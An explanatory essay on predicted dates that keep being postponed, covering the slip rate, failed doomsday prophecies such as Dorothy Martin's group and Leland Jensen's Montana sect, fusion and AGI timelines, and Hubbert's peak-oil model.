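# Predicted dates that are postponed again and again, and what the revisions say about a forecaster

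## What counts as postponing a predicted date?

People who predict a major event often give a date for it, and many name a later one when that date approaches or passes. Preachers have done this with the end of the world, geologists with the peak of world oil production, and AI researchers with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Predicted dates can also move earlier, as several for AGI did in 2026. Whether a revision should count against the forecaster depends on what was changed and when.

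Joshua Mhlakela, a South African pastor, predicted that the rapture, in which some Christians expect Jesus to take believers up to heaven, would come on 23 or 24 September 2025. Both days passed without it. NZ Skeptics' *Why was the rapture predicted for September the 24th* (2025) reports that on the 25th a friend rang to tell him that Jesus probably keeps the older Julian calendar, which runs 13 days behind the modern one. According to ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Who Gave New Rapture Dates Is ‘One of the Biggest Scumbags’* (2025), Mhlakela told his followers to add 13 days, which moved the dates to 6 and 7 October. The rapture did not come then either. The sociologist Landon Schnabel, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rapture 2025 Is Back On* (2025), describes the sequence as "prediction, failure, reinterpretation, new prediction".

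Mhlakela had made a *dated forecast*, a claim that a named event will happen at, by or around a stated time. By 25 September he had an *expired date*, a predicted date that has passed without the event. His October dates were a *reset*, a new date from the same source for the same event after the old one has expired. If a different pastor had predicted the October dates, each man would have had one failure and neither would have reset a date.

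It can be hard to tell whether two dates are for the same event. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, predicted that the world would end in 1994, blamed a mathematical error when it did not, and settled on 21 May 2011. This was clearly a postponement. When that day also passed, he said it had been "an invisible judgment day" and that the physical end would come on 21 October. The World's *Harold Camping* (2011) treated October as a new date. But according to a New York Times report excerpted in Aphelis' *If six o'clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes* (2011), Camping had guaranteed 21 October all along, as the end of five months of disasters that would begin in May. By that account, he kept both dates and changed his story about what had happened in May. He therefore postponed the date once or twice, depending on how the event is described.

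### Moving the date before it arrives

Many forecasters change a predicted date before it arrives. Such a change is an *advance revision*, and a long run of them can add up to a large delay without any predicted date expiring. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope is an example. *JWST Delays*, a page on explain xkcd, a wiki that annotates the web comic xkcd, lists the planned launch year at various times from 1997 on. In 1997 NASA planned to launch in 2007. By 2006 the planned year was 2014, by 2011 it was 2018, and the telescope launched in 2021. About ten changes moved the launch by 14 years, and NASA made each one before the previously planned year arrived.

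Forecasters who revise a predicted date before it arrives sometimes move it earlier. The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's date for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved up their dates for a later milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. All of them now thought it likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

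The difference between a reset and an advance revision matters when judging a forecaster's record. A reset follows a failure that anyone can check. An advance revision leaves no such failure, because the forecaster withdrew the old date before it arrived. The forecaster may be updating honestly or avoiding ever being wrong, and a single revision isn't enough to tell which.

A forecaster who always puts an event the same number of years away has not necessarily let any forecast expire before revising it. Physicists have joked for decades that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. If someone predicts fusion "in thirty years" once every decade, each forecast still has twenty years to run when the next one replaces it. If someone predicts it "next year" every other year, each date passes before the next forecast is made.

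### What the date stands for

To tell whether a predicted date has moved, we need to know what kind of date it was. Camping predicted a single day, 21 May. Mhlakela gave a two-day window, and a window expires only when its last day ends. "By 2030" sets a deadline, so the forecast is correct if the event happens at any time before it. "Around 2030" has no agreed end, so its author can decide in 2032 whether it has failed.

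Some published dates are targets rather than predictions. In January 2020 NASA was working towards launching the Webb telescope in March 2021, but the project itself estimated only a 12 percent chance of meeting that date, according to *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The next delay might have surprised a reader who took March 2021 for NASA's best guess, but it can hardly have surprised the project's analysts.

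It is even less clear whether the year in which a story is set counts as a predicted date. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a very fast route to superhuman AI. One of its authors, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, told readers to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, "not our precise median", though it is natural to read the year in the title as the one its authors expected. Another author, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large points, and that it was debatable whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever" for the dates.

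That debate is worth having, because the two can lie years apart. The *mode* is the single most likely year. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2026:

| Year | Chance that the event happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 8% | 12% |
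| 2028 | 12% | 24% |
| 2029 | 10% | 34% |
| 2030 | 8% | 42% |
| 2031 | 7% | 49% |
| 2032 | 6% | 55% |
| 2033–2040 | 25% (about 3% a year) | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% (thinly spread) | |

The mode is 2028, since no other year has as much as 12%. The median is 2032, the year in which the running total passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because the event cannot happen before the forecast begins but could happen decades afterward, and the small probabilities for those later years add up. This forecaster can truthfully say that 2028 is the most likely year and that there is a 76% chance the event will not have happened by the end of 2028.

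Suppose a newspaper asks a forecaster in January for the most likely year (the mode) and prints "2028", then asks in June for the 50% year (the median) and prints "2032". Readers see a four-year postponement, although the forecaster has not changed the forecast. The mistake can even hide a move in the opposite direction. If new evidence had brought the median forward from 2032 to 2030 by June, the newspaper would still have reported a two-year delay. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared an old mode of theirs with a new median.

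### The slip rate

Once two dates are of the same kind and refer to the same event, one can measure how fast the prediction is moving. The *slip rate* is the number of years by which the predicted date moves later for each calendar year that passes:

slip rate = (new predicted date − old predicted date) ÷ (time between the two predictions)

A hypothetical forecaster predicts an event for 2010 when writing in 2000, for 2018 when writing in 2008, and for 2030 when writing in 2020. The date moved 8 years in the first 8 years and 12 years in the next 12, so the slip rate is 1 throughout and each prediction puts the event ten years away. The 2008 change was an advance revision because 2010 had not yet arrived, while the 2020 change was a reset because 2018 had already passed. The slip rate does not distinguish the two, so a reader has to look at the dates as well.

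At a slip rate of 0, the predicted date stays the same and gets closer as time passes. Between 0 and 1, the date moves later more slowly than time passes, so an event *d* years away with a steady slip rate of *s* arrives after *d* ÷ (1 − *s*) years. For example, an event ten years away with a slip rate of 0.5 arrives after twenty years. Above 1, the event gets further away the longer one waits. A negative rate means that the date is moving earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder moved more than a year earlier in about three months, a rate of roughly −5. Short spans can produce extreme rates like this, so one should not read much into them. A positive rate is not a fault in itself, since every year that passes without the event rules that year out and pushes a sound forecaster's median later.

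Project managers use the same idea in a graph. Oracle's *Milestones Slip Chart* describes one that plots each task's estimated finish date against the calendar date, with a diagonal guideline for comparison. On this graph, a prediction with a slip rate of 1 runs parallel to the line where the predicted date equals today's date and never reaches it. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot fusion forecasts from 1986 to 2025 this way. No forecast can lie below the diagonal, because nobody predicts a first success for a past year. The forecasts will reach the diagonal when fusion power arrives.

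The joke about fusion amounts to a claim that the slip rate is 1. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested it on 45 publications that say how far off fusion is. They fitted a curve to the statements about a first demonstration plant, and reported how many years away that plant seemed at ten-year intervals. The slip rates follow by arithmetic, since the predicted date moves by the ten years elapsed plus any change in the distance:

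| Decade (approximate) | Years away at the start | Years away at the end | Movement of the predicted date | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2002 | 19.3 | 28.3 | 19.0 years later | 1.9 |
| 2002–2012 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 9.5 years later | 0.95 |
| 2012–2022 | 27.8 | 17.8 | none | 0 |

So the joke fits only the middle decade. In the 1990s the expected date for fusion moved back almost two years for every year that passed, and after 2012 it stayed at about 2040. These rates are uncertain, because the curve accounts for only about a third of the variation among the statements. Different people made the statements, so the rates describe the field rather than any one forecaster. Takeda and colleagues also counted repetitions of the joke as forecasts. For example, they recorded a 2021 article's remark that a working reactor is "always just 30 years away" as a prediction of 30 years. The choice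 of event matters as much here as the choice between mode and median. At their most pessimistic, the fitted curves put a demonstration plant 29 years away and a commercial one 53, so anyone who compared a demonstration date with a commercial one would find a delay of decades that no physicist had announced.

In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Turchi (2022) recalls that the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away after twenty years, and thirty years away after thirty. On this account, the predicted date moved twenty years for every ten that passed, a slip rate of 2. This is one man's recollection of briefings and promises, but it shows how the joke that fusion stays a constant distance away can understate the problem.

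### Judging the source and judging the event

When a source moves a predicted date, we can ask whether its record gives any reason to trust the next date it names. We can also ask how likely the event is and how soon it might come. People often treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second, usually by saying something like "they have been saying that for thirty years".

Suppose the invented source above predicts in 2030 that the event will happen in 2040. After three decades of "ten years away", the new date carries almost no information, and a reader should set it aside and rely on any other evidence about the event, which might point to 2032 or to 2100. Discrediting the forecaster doesn't change when the event will happen. For example, Turchi notes that people used to make the thirty-years joke about electric rocket propulsion too, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it.

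The latest official date can be a better forecast than an extrapolation from past delays, even when the source has a poor record. When NASA planned to launch the Webb telescope in 2021, the xkcd comic *JWST Delays* drew a line through the agency's successive launch dates. The line showed the planned launch slipping by about eight months for every year that passed, which was a fair summary of NASA's record, and it implied a launch in late 2026. The telescope launched in 2021. The comic was a joke, and this is only one case.

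Two serious attempts at the same conversion for fusion reached opposite conclusions. Rafelski and Steinmetz, who favour laser-driven fusion and regard the large international reactor project ITER as an obstacle to it, fitted straight lines to the forecasts and concluded that conventional magnetic fusion would not be available in the foreseeable future. Takeda and colleagues fitted curves to similar material and concluded that progress towards fusion power was accelerating. Both data sets consist of what people wrote about fusion and include no plasma measurements, and the conclusions differed largely because one analysis used lines and the other used curves.

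A source's record still matters. In November 2026, when several AI forecasters had just moved their dates earlier, the commentator Zvi (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that what matters is what happens next, not past predictive failures. This is sound advice about the event, at least for someone who can examine the evidence on AI progress directly. Most people can't, so they take the date on somebody's word, and that person's record is a large part of the evidence they have.

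## What do religious movements do when the date passes, and passes again?

The best evidence on groups that set one date after another comes from a sect in Montana, where two leaders stayed fervent through a long run of failures while the members gradually stopped preparing. The common claim that believers grow more fervent when a prophecy fails comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a flying-saucer group near Chicago whose leader had predicted a flood. Archival research in Festinger's papers has since badly undermined that account.

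### The flood predicted for 21 December 1954

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) draws on saucer magazines, newspapers and the psychologists' own notes to retell the story of Dorothy Martin, the housewife who led the Chicago group. Martin believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, and she took down many of them by automatic writing, in which the writer believes that an outside force is moving the hand. In 1954 she received word this way that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would collect her and her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job shortly before the date because he had been trying to convert student patients.

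Festinger and his colleagues read about the prediction in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. They wanted to test an idea that Festinger soon published as the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done, and try to reduce the discomfort. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy can't undo the loss, and he can't easily deny that the flood never came. Festinger expected such a person to explain the failure away and then look for converts, because other people's agreement would make the belief easier to keep.

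He did not expect this of everyone who had ever believed a prediction. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions that he and his co-authors laid down:

1. The believers hold the belief with deep conviction.
2. They have committed themselves to it by important actions that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it clearly.
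4. There is undeniable evidence that it was wrong.
5. The believers have the support of others who share the belief.

On the night of 20 December Martin sent her followers out to the backyard several times to meet a saucer, but none came. Early the next morning she received what became known as the Christmas message, which said the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Its members had turned away most reporters before the date, but now they contacted the press themselves. They announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hoped the aliens would come then. Festinger and his colleagues took this new eagerness for publicity as their main evidence that the failure had made the believers recruit harder.

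### Kelly's case against the book

The claim that recruiting increased depends on the group having done little of it beforehand. Festinger wrote in 1957 that the group had made only a brief effort to attract followers, in August and September 1954, before turning secretive. Kelly found evidence of much more. In April and May of that year, Martin was already writing down messages with instructions to gather people and spread the news. Later messages included instructions for Lillian Laughead to send copies to every saucer club she could reach in the United States. The magazine *Roundhouse* published Charles Laughead's first letter about the flood in September, with an announcement of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings, and published a second letter in October. The psychologists had believed that the first letter was never printed.

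Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker than this. He quotes a note by Riecken from 18 December on the amount of proselytizing, and another from the 19th on how Martin was handing callers over to "lieutenants". By then the saucers had already failed to arrive once, so a defender of the book could say that these were reactions to that failure. Kelly complains, with reason, that the psychologists sorted similar events to suit themselves. They treated an hour that Martin spent converting a cemetery-plot salesman in early December as part of the quiet period, but an hour and a half with an air force sergeant on the 18th as a sign of new fervour. Kelly has the same difficulty deciding which events count as before the failure. His material from the spring and summer avoids this problem, and is enough to show that the group was recruiting before any saucer had failed to arrive.

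Kelly also argues that the belief did not last. The group broke up within weeks. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of committal to a mental hospital, and Festinger and his colleagues blamed such outside pressure for the collapse. But in 1955 Martin told the editor of a saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She channelled messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which contains a defence of the flood prediction or the Christmas message. Kelly found no record of the Laugheads promoting either afterwards, although they kept writing and speaking to audiences who might have welcomed it.

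The psychologists had also taken an active part in the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry", treated him as a spiritual authority and told him that he was a favourite son of God. When the saucers failed to come and she produced a first message to explain it, Riecken mocked the message and walked out. Laughead followed him outside, where Riecken said that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered with a long speech about everything he had given up, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened up at this and started writing the Christmas message.

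The paid observers took part in the group, and according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, they and the researchers made up a third of it. One of them, Elizabeth Williams, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man who saved her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of such people as independent confirmation of her prophecy. Williams later faked automatic writing for another member, and when a university psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams told her to stop the investigation. Martin wrote psychology's most famous explanation of a failed prophecy just after a psychologist had pushed her to replace an earlier explanation, so nobody can know what she would have written without him.

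### How much of the theory survives?

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on proselytizing was too narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief despite the failure. Kelly answers that UFO belief was never the belief in question. Festinger and his colleagues cited the Millerites, an American Christian movement whose prediction that Jesus would return in 1844 had failed, and they didn't think this failure had refuted Christianity. By the same standard, a person who stops believing in the predicted flood but still believes in flying saucers has given up the belief that events refuted. Gulyas and Kelly do not really disagree about what happened to Martin. She dropped a dated forecast and kept the view of the world that had produced it, as people can also do with a secular forecast.

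Kelly's word for what Martin did, "recanted", may still be too strong. Charles Laughead suggested to the same magazine editor that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. This reinterprets the failure and is a mild example of what Festinger expected.

The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author defend the theory of cognitive dissonance in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to a New Yorker article that had raised similar doubts. They point to thousands of experiments on how people react after making hard choices or acting against their values. In one, Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and those who accepted it as genuine afterwards believed more strongly in his divinity. Harmon-Jones and her co-author add that the original theory does not imply that belief always intensifies, or that it does so for ever. These points are a fair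 defence of the theory, but they give less support to the claim about prophecy, because the divinity of Jesus has no date that can pass. And if the intensification may be brief, we can learn little from the theory about a movement that has missed its fifth or tenth date.

Kelly goes further and accuses the psychologists of knowing that their central claims were false. Their notes do show that they left out earlier recruiting they knew about. Festinger's accounts also changed. The 1956 book counted only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, but a year later he described a group of 25 to 30 who believed completely. However, a commenter in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, who claims no expertise, notes that evidence that the psychologists interfered is not evidence that they deliberately lied. The same commenter finds it funny that,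 if Kelly is right, the psychologists themselves made a bold prediction, saw it fail, explained the failure away and set about winning converts.

Other researchers who looked for the same reaction mostly did not find it. Hardyck and Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group that had expected an apocalypse. Kelly reports that they did not find lasting conviction combined with new recruiting. Their paper is subtitled "A Report of a Failure to Replicate".

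### Do groups outlive a failed date?

Scholars of new religions doubted the claim about recruiting long before Kelly opened the archive, but most still accepted that groups usually survive. J. Gordon Melton concluded in 1985 that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails". According to a summary of his article in The Journalist's Resource, members may not regard a failure in the physical world as a spiritual failure. Lorne Dawson, who reviewed the studies in 1999, warned against relying on Martin's group because it included so many disguised researchers, but he agreed with Festinger that many groups survive.

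Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that religious movements usually don't survive a failed prophecy. His first objection to the view that they do is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging only from the cases that remain visible. A group that dissolves in the month after its date leaves little for a scholar to study ten years later, while a group that survives still has a newsletter and a telephone number. The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 groups each miss a date and 30 of them survive. If scholars eventually find 24 of the survivors but only 7 of the 70 groups that dissolved, 77% of their 31 cases will be survivors, although the true survival rate is 30%.

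His second objection is that the published cases don't support the conclusion even as they stand. Both Melton and Dawson counted Martin's group as a survivor. Kelly reports that of Melton's five examples of survival, two fell apart at once, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Dawson listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although his own source acknowledged that it no longer existed. Across all the case studies, Kelly finds that the groups most often ended.

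The recount seriously weakens the older view, and survivorship bias strengthens the case against it, because most of the missing cases would have supported Kelly. But the recount does not show that failed dates caused the groups to break up, since small religious groups often don't last long anyway. Kelly quotes the historian Greg Eghigian on the saucer clubs of the 1950s, some of which lasted no more than a few months, and describes the breakup of Martin's group as typical of them. To find out what effect a failed date has, researchers would want to compare groups that set dates with similar groups that never did.

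Kelly also suggests that groups tend to last longer when they base a date on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they base it on a leader's psychic powers or private revelation. This makes sense, because followers of a preacher who miscalculated from the Book of Daniel can blame his arithmetic and still trust the Bible. There seems to be little reason to keep trusting a voice from space after it was wrong about the flood.

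### Twenty dates in Montana

Martin never reset her date, apart from the missed pickups and the hope for Christmas Eve, so we can't learn from her group what happens when a leader keeps setting dates. Balch and colleagues followed a group that reset its dates for fifteen years.

Leland Jensen was a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana. Mainstream followers of the Baha'i faith, a religion that began in nineteenth-century Iran, had expelled him in 1960 in a dispute over who should lead them. In 1969 a court convicted him of sexually molesting a fifteen-year-old patient. Shortly after he entered prison, he felt a presence that told him he was the Promised Joshua of the Book of Zechariah, and he concluded that he was to establish a new Baha'i government after a nuclear holocaust. He recruited fellow prisoners, won parole in 1973 and founded the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant. The group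 probably never had more than 200 members. They were bookish, and about a third had college degrees.

Balch's team counted twenty dated predictions up to 1995. Jensen made the first two, for 1980 and 1986. Neal Chase, who became the group's chief interpreter of scripture, made the other eighteen in the 1990s with Jensen's approval. The count may be low, because the team also mentions two more dates that Jensen named right after the first one failed.

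Four researchers took part in the group's life. Robert Balch observed it for eight months around the first date, and he and two students spent the night of 29 April 1980 in three of its fallout shelters. Barbara Lynn Mahnke spent eight months with it in 1986, John Domitrovich took part from 1990 to 1995, and Vanessa Morrison observed it for almost a year after that. Together they conducted 47 formal interviews with members and a few with people who had left. They saw members both before and after a date, which is a great advantage over a retrospective study. But they talked to many more people who had stayed than had left, which may make the failures look less painful than they were.

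#### 1980: shelters

Jensen announced in 1979 that a nuclear war would begin at a specific minute on 29 April 1980. He said a third of humanity would die in the first hour, and twenty years of famine and disease would follow before God's kingdom came. Members built and stocked fallout shelters, wrote books and pamphlets to prove the date, and handed out thousands of leaflets urging the people of Missoula to prepare. Balch and colleagues judge that the group met all five of Festinger's conditions.

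Nothing happened on the day, and recruiting stopped. At the first meeting afterwards, Jensen shouted at his followers to go out and teach as never before. He had brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Attendance fell sharply. The groups in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded, but nobody in the group under observation defected for six months. Those who then left usually blamed quarrels over doctrine or personal conflicts. They may have sincerely believed this, even if they also had other reasons. The members who stayed said the date had been a test, and that they had thought too much about physical survival and too little about their faith.

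#### 1986: the comet

In 1985 Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would go into orbit around the earth on 29 April 1986, pelt it with debris for a year and crash into it on 29 April 1987. Members were enthusiastic again and discussed comets at almost every meeting, but this time hardly anyone prepared. They had already dismantled the shelters, and Jensen assured them that Missoula, high in the mountains and home to the Promised One, would be safe.

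Members also began to protect themselves from disappointment by explaining a possible failure in advance. Some suggested that God was using the comet to distract from asteroids, some that He was testing them again, and some that Jensen was "only a man" and could be mistaken. On the eve of the date they held a potluck dinner at which nobody mentioned the comet, and the next morning they went to work. By August they were talking about spiritual readiness instead, and almost everyone ignored the 1987 date when it came.

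Jensen's two main announcements had a slip rate of 1. In 1979 he predicted the catastrophe for 1980, and in 1985 he predicted it for 1986, so it was about a year away each time.

#### 1990–1995: New York, repeatedly

Chase made predictions much more often, and mostly of smaller events. Some involved meteors or earthquakes, but most concerned a nuclear bomb that terrorists would explode in New York as a step towards Armageddon. He described the fulfilment of prophecy as a continuous process rather than a single event, which made any one failure less important.

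Smaller predictions are also easier to match with the news. Chase had predicted that New York would be destroyed on a date in late November 1992, and nothing happened. Terrorists then bombed the World Trade Center on 26 February 1993, with conventional explosives. Chase found a verse in Daniel about lives prolonged "for a season and a time", declared that a season was three months, and added three months to his November date. (Balch and colleagues print that date as both the 26th and the 29th, and only the 26th leads exactly to the day of the bombing.) Later, when a gas pipeline exploded at Edison, New Jersey, he treated it as a wake-up call for New Yorkers. Because he set eighteen dates in six years and accepted any explosion in the region as a match, he was likely to come close to a real event.

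Members paid little attention to the dates. On two occasions some packed their belongings and camped outdoors to wait for an earthquake, and a few newcomers stored survival gear, but those who had lived through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take a date seriously. At least some of these veterans had been fervent themselves and had learned from experience, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the fervent members had left and the lukewarm ones had stayed. A former vice-president of the group's governing council told the researchers that members had become "immune" to the dates and would be shocked if one of the predictions came true. By 1996 the researchers could find only one member who still placed much emphasis on them.

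Members of the group carried on with other activities, such as singing in a choir, producing a public-access television show and demonstrating against American policy towards Iraq. In 1991 Jensen set up a twelve-person council to prepare for world government. It held ever longer meetings under Robert's Rules of Order, although the group probably had fewer than a hundred members. Balch and colleagues call this *goal displacement*, in which an organisation drifts from its original aim to one it can achieve. Members did leave in growing numbers, but mainly because of doctrinal disputes and the council's interference in their private lives.

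### Seven explanations for a missed date

Balch and colleagues sort the explanations Jensen and Chase gave for their failed predictions into seven kinds. The last column of the table below adds what each kind implies about the date that had just passed.

| Explanation | Example | What it implies about the old date |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction came true spiritually | In 1986 a "spiritual stone", Jensen's own message, had hit the earth in place of the comet | It was right |
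| Another physical event fulfilled it | Phone calls from reporters as far away as Australia fulfilled a verse about a bowl of wrath poured into the air | It was right |
| The leaders miscalculated | Chase's extra "season" of three months | It was wrong, and a corrected date exists |
| It was a prediction, not a prophecy | Prophecies come from God, but the group's dates came from research and logic | It may have been wrong, but God was not |
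| The leaders had a duty to warn | If they had kept silent and New York had burned, "the blood of the people" would have been on their hands | It was never certain |
| God granted a reprieve | The group had more time to recruit the 144,000 people who would enter God's kingdom | It was right until God relented |
| It was a test | In Baha'i teaching Noah predicted the flood several times, and the false alarms sorted out the faithful | It served its purpose |

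Jensen used at least five of these explanations for the failure of 1980 alone. They are inconsistent, because if the prophecy came true spiritually on 29 April, God did not call it off, and if God called it off, nobody had miscalculated. One such explanation might be an honest attempt to understand what went wrong, but five at once suggest that the speaker will accept any explanation that leaves his authority intact. After two failed dates for the bombing of New York, Chase said that the group had made no mistake, "not even a teeny eeny one", and after five more failures he claimed a record of 100 percent.

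The same explanations turn up in other movements. Martin's Christmas message was a reprieve. Harold Camping blamed a miscalculation in 1994 and claimed an invisible fulfilment in May 2011. The friend who told Joshua Mhlakela about the Julian calendar was also suggesting a miscalculation. This explanation leads most directly to a reset because it replaces the old date with a new one. A claim that the prophecy has come true needs no new date, and a reprieve can last indefinitely.

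An explanation for one failed date can also serve as a disclaimer before the next. Ordinary members in Montana did this in 1986, when they suggested in advance that the comet might be a test. The leaders did the same in 1993. One of the dates for New York was 4 September of that year, the anniversary of the death of Jensen's wife, and before the day was over Jensen was wondering aloud whether the real date was the 8th, the anniversary of her burial. Chase still gave a next date but no longer committed himself to it, saying beforehand that he didn't really care whether the bomb went off "today, tomorrow, or next year".

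### Leaders and members

Even with these hedges, Jensen and Chase behaved much as Festinger would have expected. They issued strident press releases before each date and quickly sent out more after each failure, including some to the Vatican and the United Nations. They gave interviews and pressed their followers to recruit. Members, meanwhile, behaved quite differently. One of Jensen's staunchest supporters told prospective recruits not to take Chase's predictions seriously and admitted that people wished he would stop making them.

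Festinger's theory can explain part of the difference. A leader who has just gone on television to guarantee the destruction of New York has made a commitment that is hard to undo, while a member who has bought no supplies and told nobody has little to explain. But the theory doesn't explain 1980, when members had made the heavy commitments it requires and still left the books in the box. Balch and colleagues conclude that the theory does not distinguish leaders from followers or cover the effect of repeated failures. They call their study more suggestive than conclusive, which is right because it covered a single small group.

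Outsiders have reason to be careful about inferring what a group's members believe from its confident announcements. Anyone who followed the sect through its press releases would have thought it as apocalyptic in 1995 as in 1980, although its members had mostly stopped listening.

### The Millerites and the Jehovah's Witnesses

Fervour does not always decline from one date to the next. William Miller, a farmer and preacher in New York State, calculated from the Bible that Jesus would return in about 1843, and later specified the twelve months up to 21 March 1844. When that period passed, his follower Samuel Snow worked out a new and much more exact date, 22 October 1844. Miller accepted it only in the last few weeks, so whether it was a reset depends on whether we treat Miller or the movement as the source. By most accounts the October date aroused more excitement than the earlier one, and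 some believers left their crops in the fields.

After October most of the movement scattered. A small group decided that they had the right date but had misunderstood the event, and that on 22 October Jesus had begun a new phase of his work in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which does not set dates, grew out of this group. Like the Montana sect, it outlived the failure because it stopped depending on predictions, though the Adventists did so out of conviction and Jensen's followers because they lost interest.

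The Jehovah's Witnesses set dates for much longer. Conway Hall lists 1874, 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975 as years for which they or their founder, Charles Taze Russell, predicted the end. In 1920 Russell's successor, Joseph Rutherford, coined the slogan "Millions now living will never die!" The movement has millions of members today, so failed prophecies are not always fatal. But Kelly cites two studies, by Zygmunt (1970) and Singelenberg (1989), which found that failed predictions reduced or harmed the Witnesses' recruiting. Singelenberg studied the effect of the 1975 date in the Netherlands. The increase in recruiting that Festinger predicted did not appear, even though the movement survived.

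*How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010) offers a more sympathetic reading, in which the Witnesses use prophecy mainly to discern a divine plan in history and only secondarily to predict the future. In this reading, their dates changed chiefly because their understanding of biblical chronology changed, not because predictions had failed. The two causes are difficult to separate. The same article places one major change of chronology in 1935, after 1914, 1918 and 1925 had all passed. People who revise their calculations only after a date has passed may be correcting a real error, but the passed date probably prompted them to look for it.

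The Millerites and the Witnesses both based their dates on the Bible, which fits Kelly's account of which groups survive. They are also famous partly because something of each movement survived, so they don't show how often that happens. Conway Hall mentions a less familiar movement, the Catholic Apostolic Church, which expected Jesus between 1838 and 1855. Its founders had not arranged for anyone to replace the clergy after 1855, so the church died out. The Montana sect was better prepared. When Jensen died in August 1996, Chase took over and the meetings went on as before.

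## Why did the predicted date of peak oil keep moving?

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its highest level and begins a lasting decline. Geologists have predicted it for 1995, for 2000 and for a specific day in 2005. Unlike Leland Jensen, whose followers in Montana mostly had to take his word for his dates, the geologists published their method and the numbers they used. Their dates moved mainly because one of those numbers, the amount of recoverable oil, kept turning out larger than they had assumed.

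### Hubbert's curve

In 1956 the American geologist M. King Hubbert predicted when oil production would peak in the United States and in the world. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, describes Hubbert's reasoning in order to attack it. Hubbert assumed that production must start and end at zero, and that the area under the annual production curve must equal all the oil that people will ever extract. Countless curves meet both conditions, but Hubbert drew a single bell-shaped one by hand. He did not formally base his curves on the logistic equation until 1982.

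In the logistic version, Q is the oil extracted so far, U is all the oil that people will ever recover, and k is a growth parameter. Production per year is

production = k × Q × (1 − Q/U)

While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows by roughly k a year, or 5% if k is 0.05. As Q rises, the bracket shrinks and slows the growth. Production is highest when Q is exactly half of U, so the peak comes when half the recoverable oil is gone. If people have extracted an amount Q0 by the year t0, then

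peak date = t0 + (1/k) × ln(U/Q0 − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that the world has used 900 billion barrels and that k is 0.05. The third column of this table gives the result for three estimates of U:

| Recoverable oil, U (billion barrels) | U/Q0 − 1 | Years until the peak if k stays at 0.05 | Years until the peak if k is refitted to today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
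| 2,700 | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| 3,600 | 3 | 22 | 33 |

I included the last column because holding k fixed understates the delay. With k at 0.05, the three rows imply that the world produces 22.5, 30 and 34 billion barrels a year today, but forecasters know today's production. If it is 22.5 billion, a larger U requires a smaller k, which means slower growth and a later peak.

In either column, doubling the oil postpones the peak by a few decades at most, because rising production uses up the extra supply faster. Starting from the first row, one more billion barrels delays the peak by only about eight days. People who used the method found this reassuring, since a modest error in U would hardly change the date. But the actual errors were larger than that, and nearly all went in the same direction.

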